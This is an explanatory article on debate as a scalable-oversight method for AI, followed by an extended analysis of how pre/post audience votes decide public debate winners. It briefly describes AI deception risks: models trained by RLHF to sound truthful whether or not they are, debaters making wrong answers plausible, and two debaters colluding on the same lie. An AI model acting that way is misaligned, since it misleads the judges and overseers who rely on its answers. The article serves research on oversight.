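# Debate as an oversight method: can judges who hear both sides tell which is right, and what do vote shifts measure?

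## What is debate as an oversight method, and what do audience votes measure?

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI models argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The proposal dates from 2018 and is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone.

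Public debate series use a similar format for a different purpose. Two sides argue over a motion, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gained more support wins. These votes measure how far opinion moved. Someone supervising an AI needs to know whether the judge reached the right answer, and a large shift in opinion does not show that by itself.

### The supervision problem

Developers rely heavily on human judgment to train language models. In a common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score well. This works to the extent that people can tell good outputs from bad ones.

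How far a person can supervise an AI system depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed the method, starts with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. For other tasks, a person can't demonstrate the behaviour but can still judge the result. Nobody can work the joints of an odd robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Tasks are harder still when a person can't judge the result even by looking at it, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw in the answer is too subtle. OpenAI's 2018 announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate*, gives the example of an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* gives the more everyday example of asking a model for candidate drug molecules against a new disease.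 The request is most valuable when the model can do better than any human expert, but then no human expert can vouch for the answer.

A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right still gives it a score, and the model still learns from that score. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. The worry grows as models become more capable, because they get better at making wrong answers plausible.

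### The debate game

The 2018 proposal brings in a second AI to help the judge. In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1.

The point values come from *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a later set of slides that also suggests a length of 20 to 100 sentences. The original paper includes a sample instruction for the judge: the winner is the agent who said "the most useful true thing".

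The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A debater that wins with probability *p* earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and can only do better by winning more often. Each debater therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two debaters who can both be rewarded could settle on the same lie.

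"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alice. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. A judge who stopped at Alice's objection would have given the wrong verdict, and one who stopped before it would have picked Bali without considering passports. The debate is supposed to end when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, however sure the judge feels before then.

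Shifts in the judge's opinion can serve as a warning in this scheme. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If every new statement still swings that opinion at the end of the debate, the method is not working.

Developers would use the reward to train a model, letting it play against copies of itself, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing systems, and adjusting it towards whatever wins. Human judges are slow and expensive, so another model could learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. The verdicts therefore serve mainly to train the model, and a wrong verdict reinforces the wrong behaviour.

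The all-or-nothing reward encourages a debater who is behind to gamble, as in other games, and the gamble may be a misleading claim. A remedy mentioned in the 2018 paper is a graded score, where the judge awards Alice any number *a* between −1 and 1 and Bob receives −*a*. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version of this in use. If the judge is 75 per cent confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B gets a small negative one.

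In the original game, both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign them opposing answers, one right and one wrong. Otherwise, both debaters might argue for the truth, particularly if they are humans, or models already trained to be truthful, and the experiment couldn't test whether judges can spot the false side.

Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Even if that is true, the judge still has to recognise the refutation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open question whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. OpenAI conceded that people might be poor judges, either because they lack the ability or because they believe what they want to believe. *AI Safety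 Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that could extend a good judge's reasoning but could equally magnify a bad judge's prejudices. Finding out which happens requires running debates and checking whether the verdicts are correct, rather than only reasoning about the rules.

### What to compare a debate with

If judges reach the right answer in 80 per cent of debates, that figure alone doesn't show that debate helped them. They may have known the answers beforehand, or they might have done just as well with one adviser as with two. Researchers use a comparison condition to test each possibility.

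In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and decides without hearing any advocate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this as a baseline across nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (an LLM is a large language model). The baseline matters most when the judge might already know the answer, whether from general knowledge or, for an AI judge, from its training text. If judges score 80 per cent unaided and 80 per cent after a debate, the debate has not improved their accuracy. For tasks where only the debaters can read the source article during the debate, Kenton and colleagues also tested the judge with the full article, which gives a rough idea of how well the same judge could do with all the evidence.

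In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it in experiments with human debaters, who argued about short science fiction stories that the judge could not read. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also doubled the consultant's text allowance so that the judge received as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. The remaining difference is that nobody contradicts the consultant. Consultancy is also meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert deals with one expert who may be seeking approval for something false.

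Consultancy is a harsh worst case because a judge who believed every consultant would be right exactly half the time, whereas a real AI assistant may be right far more often. Kenton and colleagues therefore warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and they looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer the model would have chosen anyway. If debate beats consultancy, then an opponent is worth having when the adviser may well be wrong. Testing whether the judge gains anything from listening to advocates requires a comparison with direct answering. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares all three methods to see which gives a weaker judge the best reward label for training on a stronger model's answer.

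Another way to find out what judges knew at the start is to ask them. Michael and colleagues had each judge state a probability for the two answers before the debaters spoke. Since the judges had not read the stories, which were fiction, they gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent at the start of 91 per cent of debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people do have prior beliefs, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with the correct general belief and half with the mistaken one. Each judge picked an answer, read a debate and picked again.

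### Votes before and after a public debate

Many public debates also choose a winner by asking the audience twice. In an Oxford-style debate, named after the Oxford Union, two sides argue for and against a statement called the motion. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes the procedure. Audience members vote on the motion before anyone speaks, and the organisers keep the result secret until the end. The debaters give opening remarks in turn, question each other under a moderator, take audience questions and make two-minute closing statements. The audience then votes again, and the side with the greater percentage change wins.

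Open to Debate is an American non-profit that began in 2006 as Intelligence Squared U.S. and was renamed in 2023. The Munk Debates, which started in Toronto in 2008, also poll their audiences before and after each debate, as does the Soho Forum, a libertarian-leaning debate society. Voters usually have a third option besides for and against. At the Soho Forum it is "undecided", according to director Gene Epstein's statement of the rules, *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. Organisers differ somewhat in how they calculate the result from the two votes, but all of them reward gains over the first vote.

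The reason for counting gains is that an audience may arrive with a strong leaning, and a single final vote would then give the win to the side that started with more supporters. Cambridge Union's *Debating Guide Cheat Sheet* (2026) recommends the two-vote method as a test of "persuasion rather than popularity". That is a fair description of the method's aim, though persuasion is a more modest aim than truth. Epstein regards the voting mainly as a way to add some drama to the evening.

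### Verdict, vote shift and accuracy

A debate can yield a verdict, a vote shift or a measure of accuracy, and the three are easily confused. A verdict is a decision about which side is right, made by one judge or by the majority of an audience. A vote shift is the change in a side's share of the vote from before the debate to after it, in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, so calculating it requires knowing that answer.

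Judges' accuracy and the shift in their votes can give opposite results. If 90 of 100 judges favour the right answer before a debate and 80 favour it afterwards, their final accuracy is 80 per cent and the majority verdict is correct. But under public debate rules that score the shift in votes, the wrong side wins because it gained ten percentage points.

A vote shift can be read as a gain in accuracy only when it is known which side is right. At a debate on the motion "Globalization Has Undermined America's Working Class", Open to Debate recorded a rise from 45 to 61 per cent in the share of the live audience against the motion, a shift of 16 points. This is a net figure, so people who moved in opposite directions cancel out. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the share of human judges choosing the correct statement also rose by about 16 points over a debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per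 cent. That shift is a gain in accuracy because the experimenters had written one true and one false statement for each debate. The shift in the globalisation debate is a gain for the side that opposed the motion, but it does not show whether that side was right.

Most public motions have no known correct answer because they mix facts with values or depend on disputed predictions. In June 2023 a Munk Debates audience heard the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The opposing side won by three points, but nobody could check that night whether it was right. A few motions are forecasts that may later prove right or wrong, such as one from 2011 that North America faced a Japan-style era of high unemployment and slow growth, but the organisers still have to declare a winner on the night.

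Experimenters can check whether judges are right because they choose questions with known answers. A supervisor turns to debate when no trusted answer exists. Much like the organiser of a public debate, the supervisor can see what the judges decided and how far their opinions moved, but not whether they were right. Results from questions with known answers are useful to the supervisor only if they carry over to questions without them. Can judges who hear both sides tell which is right, and do shifts in their opinions show which side that is?

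## How do votes taken before and after a debate decide the winner?

An audience that votes before and after a debate produces six percentages: the shares for the motion, against it and undecided in each vote. Picking a winner from these numbers requires a rule, and sensible rules can give opposite results for the same debate.

### The rules

The two sides are For and Against. Let *F*₀, *A*₀ and *U*₀ be the percentages of the audience who are for, against and undecided before the debate, and *F*₁, *A*₁ and *U*₁ the percentages after it.

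Under a final majority rule, For wins if *F*₁ > *A*₁. The organiser doesn't need the first vote at all.

Most public debate series instead reward the larger gain in percentage points. For wins if

*F*₁ − *F*₀ > *A*₁ − *A*₀.

*Winning a Debate*, Dylan O'Connell's analysis of the Intelligence Squared U.S. series, gives an example in which For rises from 40 to 45 per cent and Against rises from 35 to 43. Against wins because it gained eight points and For gained five, although For still has more supporters.

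Open to Debate, as that series is now called, describes its rule as the greater "percentage change", which could mean relative growth instead of percentage points. By relative growth, a side that rose from 10 to 15 per cent would beat one that rose from 50 to 60. In practice the series counts points, so the second side would win. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, applied the same criterion to 108 of its debates from 2006 to 2015. In one, on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", For gained 20 points and Against gained 5. Three of the 108 debates ended in a tie, and in 30 per cent the two sides' gains differed by less than ten points. The Soho Forum also counts points, but Epstein regards any win by less than five as a dead heat, and 14 of its first 60 debates were that close.

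A conversion rule looks at how persuasive each side was with the people it had to persuade. This requires knowing how individuals moved. Write *AF* for the percentage of the whole audience who started against and ended for, *UF* for those who started undecided and ended for, and so on, with the starting position first. For wins if

*AF* / *A*₀ > *FA* / *F*₀ and *UF* / *U*₀ > *UA* / *U*₀.

To win, For must persuade a larger share of its initial opponents than Against does of its own, and also a larger share of the undecided. O'Connell calls this the "Undisputed Metric" because it gives no winner when one side does better with opponents and the other does better with the undecided.

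*How To Win At Open To Debate*, an article that Open to Debate published about 119 of its debates, uses a different measure. It leaves out the undecided and compares For's share of the decided vote, *F* / (*F* + *A*), before and after. By this measure, the average shift towards the winning side was 10.3 points. The result can favour a different side from the usual rule. Suppose For goes from 60 to 75 per cent and Against from 10 to 20, with all the new votes coming from the undecided. For has gained more points, but its share of the decided vote has fallen from 86 to 79 per cent.

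### The same totals, different movements

A transition table shows how the voters who started in each position voted after the debate. It has a row for each starting position and a column for each final one. The row totals give the results of the first vote, and the column totals give the results of the second.

O'Connell borrows an example from a statistician who posts as whuber on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Before the debate the audience is 20 per cent for, 60 per cent against and 20 per cent undecided. Afterwards it is 30, 40 and 30. For has gained ten points and Against has lost twenty, so under the usual rule For wins easily. But whuber's conversion rates, applied to an audience of 1,000, give this table:

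| | Ended for | Ended against | Ended undecided | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started for | 62 | 72 | 66 | 200 |
| Started against | 174 | 256 | 170 | 600 |
| Started undecided | 64 | 72 | 64 | 200 |
| Second vote | 300 | 400 | 300 | 1,000 |

Against won over 72 of the 200 people who started on For's side, or 36 per cent. For won over 174 of the 600 who started on Against's side, or 29 per cent. Against also won over more of the undecided, 36 per cent to For's 32. So Against wins under the conversion rule, even though it lost a third of its support. For gained more people from Against than it lost to Against because it had three times as many opponents to persuade.

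The same two votes could also have come from a much quieter evening:

| | Ended for | Ended against | Ended undecided | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started for | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Started against | 80 | 400 | 120 | 600 |
| Started undecided | 20 | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| Second vote | 300 | 400 | 300 | 1,000 |

Here For kept all its supporters and Against converted nobody, so For wins under both rules. Only 220 people changed their vote, compared with 618 in whuber's version. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the two versions apart.

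Writing the usual rule in terms of individual movements shows what it rewards. For's gain minus Against's gain equals

2(*AF* − *FA*) + (*UF* − *UA*) + (*AU* − *FU*).

A voter who switches sides counts twice, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. A voter who moves from undecided to a side counts once, and so does one who moves from a side to undecided, though the conversion rule ignores that second move. In whuber's example, For's margin is 30 points, and about 10 of those come from voters who became undecided, because 170 left Against and only 66 left For. For may have weakened those 170 people's confidence in Against without persuading them of its own case, and whether that should count as winning is a matter of opinion.

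### The trigger-warnings debate

A real debate produced much the same reversal. In June 2018, Intelligence Squared U.S. held a debate before an audience in Banff, Canada, on the motion "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous". Suzanne Nossel, chief executive of the writers' organisation PEN America, and the law professor David Hudson argued that universities that enforce safe spaces end up policing speech. Ashutosh Bhagwat, another law professor, and Michael Roth, president of Wesleyan University, replied that students live on campus and need some places there to withdraw among people they trust.

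According to Open to Debate's transcript, the first vote was 57 per cent for, 25 against and 18 undecided. In the second, For fell one point to 56 per cent and Against rose ten points to 35, so the host, John Donvan, declared Against the winner.

The series had also recorded how individual voters moved. O'Connell reports that For won over 44 per cent of the people who began against the motion and 39 per cent of the undecided. Against won over 26 per cent of those who began for it and 33 per cent of the undecided. Those four rates and the totals are enough to reconstruct the whole table, here in percentages of the audience rounded to the nearest point:

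| | Ended for | Ended against | Ended undecided | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started for | 38 | 15 | 4 | 57 |
| Started against | 11 | 14 | 0 | 25 |
| Started undecided | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Second vote | 56 | 35 | 9 | 100 |

The For side gained 11 points from Against and 7 from the undecided (18 in total), but lost 15 to Against and 4 to the undecided (19 in total), so it finished one point down. The Against side gained 15 points from For and 6 from the undecided (21 in total) and lost 11 to For, so it finished ten points up.

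The For side persuaded a larger share of each group it had to win over, but only a quarter of the audience had started out against it. To offset the 15 points it lost to Against, it would have had to convert 60 per cent of that quarter. Against gained those points by converting about a quarter of For's much larger camp. O'Connell compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

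For therefore won on final majority, by 56 to 35, and on conversion rates, while Against won on points gained. For's lead in conversions was wide among opponents, at 44 per cent to 26, but narrow among the undecided, at 7 per cent of the audience to 6. That is a difference of one voter in a hall of 100, and if two undecided voters had gone the other way, the conversion rule would have given no winner.

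### What happened across 88 debates

To find out how often this happens, O'Connell scraped the results of 88 debates from the Intelligence Squared website. For events since 2012, the series had published how individual voters moved between the three positions as well as the totals. O'Connell determined each debate's winner by points gained and by conversion rates, then looked for cases where the two rules gave different winners.

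There were six. Each entry in the vote columns below gives the percentages for, against and undecided.

| Motion | Before | After | Winner on points gained | Winner on conversion rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous (2018) | 57 / 25 / 18 | 56 / 35 / 9 | Against | For |
| Preserve Net Neutrality (2018) | 60 / 23 / 17 | 60 / 31 / 9 | Against | For |
| Legalize Assisted Suicide (2014) | 63 / 11 / 26 | 67 / 22 / 11 | Against | For |
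| Break Up the Big Banks (2013) | 35 / 19 / 46 | 48 / 39 / 13 | Against | For |
| Cutting the Pentagon's Budget Is a Gift to Our Enemies (2013) | 20 / 58 / 22 | 29 / 66 / 5 | For | Against |
| The GOP Must Seize the Center or Die (2013) | 63 / 14 / 23 | 65 / 28 / 7 | Against | For |

In the Pentagon debate the gains were nine points and eight, so a very small shift could have changed the winner. The other five debates were not close. In the debate about the Republican Party (the GOP), Against gained 14 points and For gained 2.

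In all six debates, the side with the better conversion rates started and finished ahead. The side that gained more points started behind. A smaller side would be expected to gain more, since it has more people to win over and fewer to lose.

The usual rule and the conversion rule contradict each other outright in only six of 88 cases, about 7 per cent. O'Connell thinks most of the results leave little doubt about which side was more convincing. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a one-sided debate at Yale where support for the motion rose from 49 to 66 per cent and opposition slipped from 27 to 25, so the side in favour won on both points gained and final majority.

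Zhang and colleagues found another reason to think that the usual rule measures something real. They counted laughter and applause in the transcripts of their 108 debates. Both sides got similar reactions during the opening statements, but the eventual winners drew more laughter in the discussion and more applause at the close. So the side that gains more points tends to be the one the audience has come to like more. This doesn't help much in choosing between the usual rule and conversion rates, because the two usually give the same winner.

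### Which way each rule leans

O'Connell also compared the winners under each rule with the starting votes, to see whether a side's initial popularity gave it an advantage.

When the final majority decided the winner, the side that was more popular at the start generally won. A few sides started behind and won after a large swing in votes.

Counting points gained removes most of that advantage, but may overcorrect when one side starts very popular. Against won six of the seven debates in which For began with at least 60 per cent. For had the better conversion rates in three of those six, which are in the table above. If both sides convert the same share of their opponents, the larger side loses more people than it gains, so votes shift towards the smaller side even when both argue equally well.

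Seven debates is a small sample, and a fair coin tossed seven times will land the same way at least six times in about one run out of eight. O'Connell then widened the group to the 11 debates in which For began with 55 per cent or more, and compared For's gains there with its gains in the rest. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks and doesn't assume the results follow a bell curve, gave a *p*-value of 0.42 per cent. If starting popularity made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than one in 200 samples.

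O'Connell warns against treating this result as conclusive. The 55 per cent cut-off was chosen after looking at the data, and anyone who tries enough cut-offs will eventually find a striking one. The 11 debates may also differ from the others in other ways, such as the number of undecided voters. No such pattern appeared when Against started far ahead. O'Connell still thinks a very popular side is probably at a disadvantage under the usual rule. However, most sides start between 20 and 50 per cent, and the rule looked reasonably fair in that range.

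The Soho Forum's results don't fit the pattern neatly either. Its audience leans libertarian, and it decides the winner by points gained. In *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, Mart (2020) found that when a libertarian position faced a non-libertarian one, the libertarian side won 16 of the 21 debates that had a winner. A sympathetic audience evidently didn't stop that side from gaining, though Mart doesn't give the starting votes, so libertarian positions may have begun with less support than the setting suggests.

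Choosing the winner by conversion rate tends to favour the side that starts out more popular. In O'Connell's data, a side that began with at least half the vote nearly always won under that rule. O'Connell's explanation is that a popular side has fewer opponents to convert, so each convert is a larger share of them, but that can't be the whole explanation. If every opponent has a one-in-five chance of switching, the expected conversion rate is 20 per cent whether there are ten opponents or a hundred, although the actual rate varies more with ten.

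Careless voting could produce the tilt. Take an audience of 100 with 60 people for, 20 against and 20 undecided. Suppose that in the first vote, one in 20 of those with an opinion presses the wrong side's button. Three supporters are recorded as opponents and one opponent as a supporter, so the recorded vote is 58 to 22. In the second vote, everyone presses the right button. The For side then appears to have converted three of 22 opponents, or 14 per cent, and the Against side one of 58 supporters, or less than 2 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. How often this happens at real debates is unknown, but it probably happens sometimes. Good Authority, a political science site, discusses a survey of American voters in which 11 per cent appeared to change their minds, and suggests that some of the switching may have been randomness in people's answers.

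### Why the two votes have to be linked

To calculate a conversion rate, the organiser needs to know how each person voted both times. A tool such as a numbered keypad or a phone app can match the two votes. The Soho Forum's app accepts only people who vote both times, according to Epstein.

The before and after totals can't determine how many people switched sides. A three-by-three table of votes before and after the debate has nine cells, and the totals fix five of them only if the other four are known and suitably placed. From the totals alone, For could have converted anywhere from none to all of its opponents in the trigger-warnings debate, and Against anywhere from none to 61 per cent of its own.

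Statisticians call this problem ecological inference. It usually arises in elections, where the secret ballot hides how individuals moved from one election to the next. Forcina (2025), in *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference*, considers 40 people who choose among three options twice. One particular set of totals fits 2,160 different tables of how people moved between the options. Forcina concludes that it is essentially impossible to work out the movements from the totals of a single table.

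Pavía and Forcina (2026), in *A new method of Ecological Inference based on the Cressie–Read power divergence*, point out that more voters make the totals more accurate but still leave the table undetermined. A method can still pick the table that best fits some criterion, such as being closest to an even spread, but that table may not be the true one. Election researchers address this by combining many polling stations and assuming that voters moved between parties at the same rates in all of them. A debate has only one pair of totals, and pooling debates on different motions would mean assuming that people change their minds at the same rates about, for example, net neutrality and assisted suicide.

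Organisers could instead ask people at the end how they voted at the beginning. But Pavía and Forcina note that in such surveys some people don't respond, some misremember and some don't want to admit to being inconsistent. Matching each person's two votes as they come in avoids the last two problems.

When a series publishes only totals, the public also can't tell how many people changed their vote. The totals from the trigger-warnings debate are consistent with only 10 per cent of the audience having done so, but in the reconstructed table 43 per cent did. After a debate on the motion "Western Democracy Is Threatening Suicide", Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* reported that 8 per cent of the audience had gone from for to against and another 8 per cent from against to for. These changes cancelled out, and the for side won because it picked up most of the undecided voters, who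 fell from 28 per cent of the audience to 6 per cent. The totals alone would not have shown that about one person in six had switched sides.

Percentages should also be reported with the number of voters. David Shera, a reader commenting on an Econlib (2020) post about the vote at an immigration debate, asked for that number and the full three-by-three table. Shera expected them to give a clearer picture, "but not necessarily a clearer result".

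### Choosing between the rules

The conversion rule would award the trigger-warnings debate to a side that lost support over the evening, which O'Connell finds wrong. O'Connell also thinks it makes little sense for the rule to treat a drift towards a 50/50 split as the normal result of an evenly matched debate. But O'Connell is uneasy about the usual rule as well, because a side can win by having more people to persuade, even if it persuades a smaller proportion of them.

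The disagreement is about what winning means. An organiser who wants to know where the audience ended up can use the final vote. One who wants to know which camp grew more can count the points each gained, and one who wants to measure each team's success relative to the number of people it had to persuade needs conversion rates. Conversion rates still leave the winner unclear when one team does better with opponents and the other with the undecided. O'Connell declares no winner in that case, but someone else might reasonably give more credit for converting an opponent, arguing that it is harder.

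Linked votes from a large audience would make all of these figures more reliable, but the organiser would still have to choose which figure decides the winner. In Banff, Donvan announced that Against had won based on the audience's votes, but under a different rule the same votes would have made the other side the winner.

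## What moves the votes besides better arguments?

An audience's votes can shift towards one side even when neither side argued better. Sometimes how the votes were split at the start is enough to cause the shift, and sometimes part of it is an error in the voting.

### The drift towards the side that starts behind

When the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan debated each other, the audience strongly favoured Caplan's position beforehand and favoured it less strongly afterwards. Another economist, Tyler Cowen, had the same experience at an Intelligence Squared debate, and Hanson began to suspect that debates in general push audiences towards an even split. He checked the results of the 27 debates the series had held by then. Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate* reports that the side with less initial support almost always gained a lot. Hanson concluded that a side the audience already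 favours shouldn't agree to debate, at least if it can refuse without looking bad.

Hanson's charts show each side's share of the whole audience, including undecided voters. A reader of Overcoming Bias noticed that the number of undecided voters nearly always fell, so both sides could gain share. A gain for the side that was behind is therefore less surprising than it looks. *Debating Economics*, a 2009 analysis of the same data by the economist Alex Tabarrok on Marginal Revolution, compares the two sides' shares among decided voters only. The side with less than half of the decided vote still tended to gain share at the other's expense.

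However, excluding undecided voters can itself create a drift. When undecided voters split evenly between the two sides, the larger side's share of the decided vote falls even though nobody has switched sides. This could explain some of the drift in Tabarrok's graph.

### Why shifts should average zero

Tabarrok found the pattern odd because a rational listener can't expect to be moved in a particular direction. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of a motion but expects a debate to leave them at 60 per cent on average should already be at 60.

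In symbols, let *M* mean that the motion is true and *E* that the debate goes well for it. Then

P(*M*) = P(*E*) × P(*M* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*M* | not *E*).

The right-hand side is the average of the listener's two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, and it has to equal the listener's present belief. Suppose the listener is now at 70 per cent and the debate has an even chance of going well. If a good showing would raise them to 80, a bad one must lower them to 60. A single debate can still move someone a long way, but the movements should cancel out over many debates.

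Tabarrok applied this to whole audiences. An organiser can word any motion in the affirmative or the negative, so it seems safe to assume the two teams are evenly matched on average. If they are, an audience that arrives split 30 to 70 should, on average, leave with the same split.

The principle applies to degrees of confidence, but audiences cast votes. A listener who is 60 per cent confident in the motion votes for it. If the debate is equally likely to raise that confidence to 80 per cent or lower it to 40, the average is still 60, as the principle requires, but the listener now has an even chance of voting against. The same goes for a listener at 40 per cent who is equally likely to end at 20 or 60. If an audience has 67 listeners of the first kind and 33 of the second, the vote starts at 67 to 33 and the expected final vote is 50 to 50. Votes can therefore move predictably towards an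 even split in a perfectly rational audience, provided that many listeners start close to 50 per cent confidence.

### Equal switching

The simplest explanation of the drift is that the same fraction of each camp switches. Let *p* be the share of the audience that supports the motion, with everyone else against it, and let *c* be the fraction of each camp that changes sides. The motion loses *cp* and gains *c*(1 − *p*), so its support changes by

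*c*(1 − *p*) − *cp* = *c*(1 − 2*p*).

This is negative when *p* is more than a half, positive when it is less, and zero when the audience is evenly split.

The Munk debate on AI in June 2023 fits the formula well. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the opening vote as 67 per cent for the motion and 33 against. If 10 per cent of each camp had switched, the change would have been 0.10 × (1 − 2 × 0.67) = −0.034, a loss of 3.4 points. Munk Debates' official page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a swing of −3 per cent and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Switching of just under 9 per cent on each side would produce that swing.

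So the two sides may have been evenly matched, but the result doesn't show that they were. The swing would have been the same if the sceptics had won over 3 of every 67 supporters and lost nobody. With a fall from 67 to 64 per cent, anywhere between 3 and 69 per cent of the audience could have changed sides. A summary published by Munk Debates (2023) nevertheless put the share who had changed their opinions at only 3 per cent, confusing the net swing with the number of people who moved. If 10 per cent of each side had switched, most of the changes would have cancelled out, leaving a net swing of about 3 points.

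Tabarrok considered equal switching and doubted it, because the world doesn't seem to be heading for a 50/50 split on everything. People largely agree, for example, that the moon is not made of blue cheese. But the formula leads to an even split only if both sides are equally persuasive. If a fraction *a* of opponents come over to the motion and a fraction *b* of supporters leave it, the share in support, *p*, stops changing when *a*(1 − *p*) = *bp*, or *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If each opponent is nine times as likely to switch as each supporter, support settles at 90 per cent. This also answers a reader of Overcoming Bias who asked why a position deserves 90 per cent support if it can't convince nine people for every one the other side convinces. A position that can do this won't lose its 90 per cent support in a debate.

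Debate organisers choose motions that able people will defend on both sides, and opinion on these motions may tend to settle at an even split. *Repulsion in controversial debate drives public opinion into fifty-fifty stalemate* (2019) describes a simulation in which people change sides only after first becoming undecided, and the two camps end up fluctuating around the same size. A simulation can show only that opinion could settle this way.

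When support is very lopsided, the larger side also has little left to gain. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 debate between IBM's Project Debater, an AI system, and the champion debater Harish Natarajan on whether to subsidise preschool. Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience favoured subsidies and 13 per cent opposed them. Project Debater, arguing in favour, could win over at most 21 per cent of the audience, and Natarajan at most 87 per cent. In Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, Caplan gives the extreme case, in which someone who defends a position that nobody holds at the start cannot lose.

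### Were the undecided really undecided?

Tabarrok preferred another explanation, that the undecided were lying. Their number fell a lot in every debate. Cowen's debate was on the motion that it is wrong to pay for sex, and Tabarrok didn't believe that 30 per cent of the audience had no view on that. He thought it even less likely that most of them had heard nothing convincing in the previous ten years and then made up their minds in one evening.

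This would help the side that starts behind only if most of the disguised voters were on that side. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that people with unpopular opinions are used to hiding them. Another pointed out that voters would then need to know which opinion was the unpopular one. They would have had to guess at Intelligence Squared, where the organisers shared the results only after the debate, according to *Winning on the Merits* (2017).

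Linked votes are a better test. If the undecided were mostly secret supporters of the smaller side, they should go to that side in the second vote. O'Connell's data in *Winning a Debate* show no clear relation between a side's starting popularity and its success with the undecided. In the six debates where points gained and conversion rates gave different winners, the undecided even favoured the side that was already ahead. O'Connell's debates are later than the ones Tabarrok looked at, and those six were selected by their results, so they are not a fair sample. Still, secret supporters seem unlikely to be the main cause of the drift.

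Tabarrok also suggested that the larger side has weaker supporters, because a popular opinion may attract people who have never thought much about it and would be easier to persuade to switch. In O'Connell's figures, however, popular sides tended to lose a smaller proportion of their supporters, though careless voting could account for some of that. The drift away from the larger side doesn't require weak supporters, because it also occurs when supporters of both sides switch at the same rate.

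### Arguments the audience hadn't heard

A debate gives both sides equal time, even when few people agree with one of them. Hanson guessed that giving a position half of a long, high-profile debate makes it seem closer in plausibility to the other side. The audience is also more likely to hear something new from the side it knows less about.

The political scientist Lee Drutman found some support for this in Open to Debate's article about 119 of its debates. The average shift was 10.3 points towards the winner, but shifts varied by subject, with a median of 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. Drutman suggested that audiences know least about science and technology, so they have more to learn and fewer strong opinions, and that party loyalty guides them less there.

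The drift towards the unpopular side varied in the same way. It was strongest on science and technology, while on politics and economics a popular position was about as likely to gain support as an unpopular one. If people on both sides switch at the same rate, there should be some drift on every subject. But where few people switch, the drift would be small and easy to miss, especially with 119 debates split among five subjects. Drutman's results therefore fit the idea that new arguments drive the drift, but they don't rule out equal switching rates as the explanation.

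Equal switching, where the same share of each camp changes sides, doesn't adequately explain the size of the shifts. The average shift towards the winner will be positive even if votes move at random, because the winner is the side they moved towards. But for equal switching to move an audience by 10.3 points from a start of 67 per cent, 30 per cent of each camp would have to change sides. Drutman also lists a swing of 46 points in favour of the motion "Men Are Finished". If no more than half of each camp switched, that motion would have had to start with 4 per cent support or less. Shifts this large need some further cause, which might be better arguments, newer ones or a provocative title that sounded more reasonable once explained.

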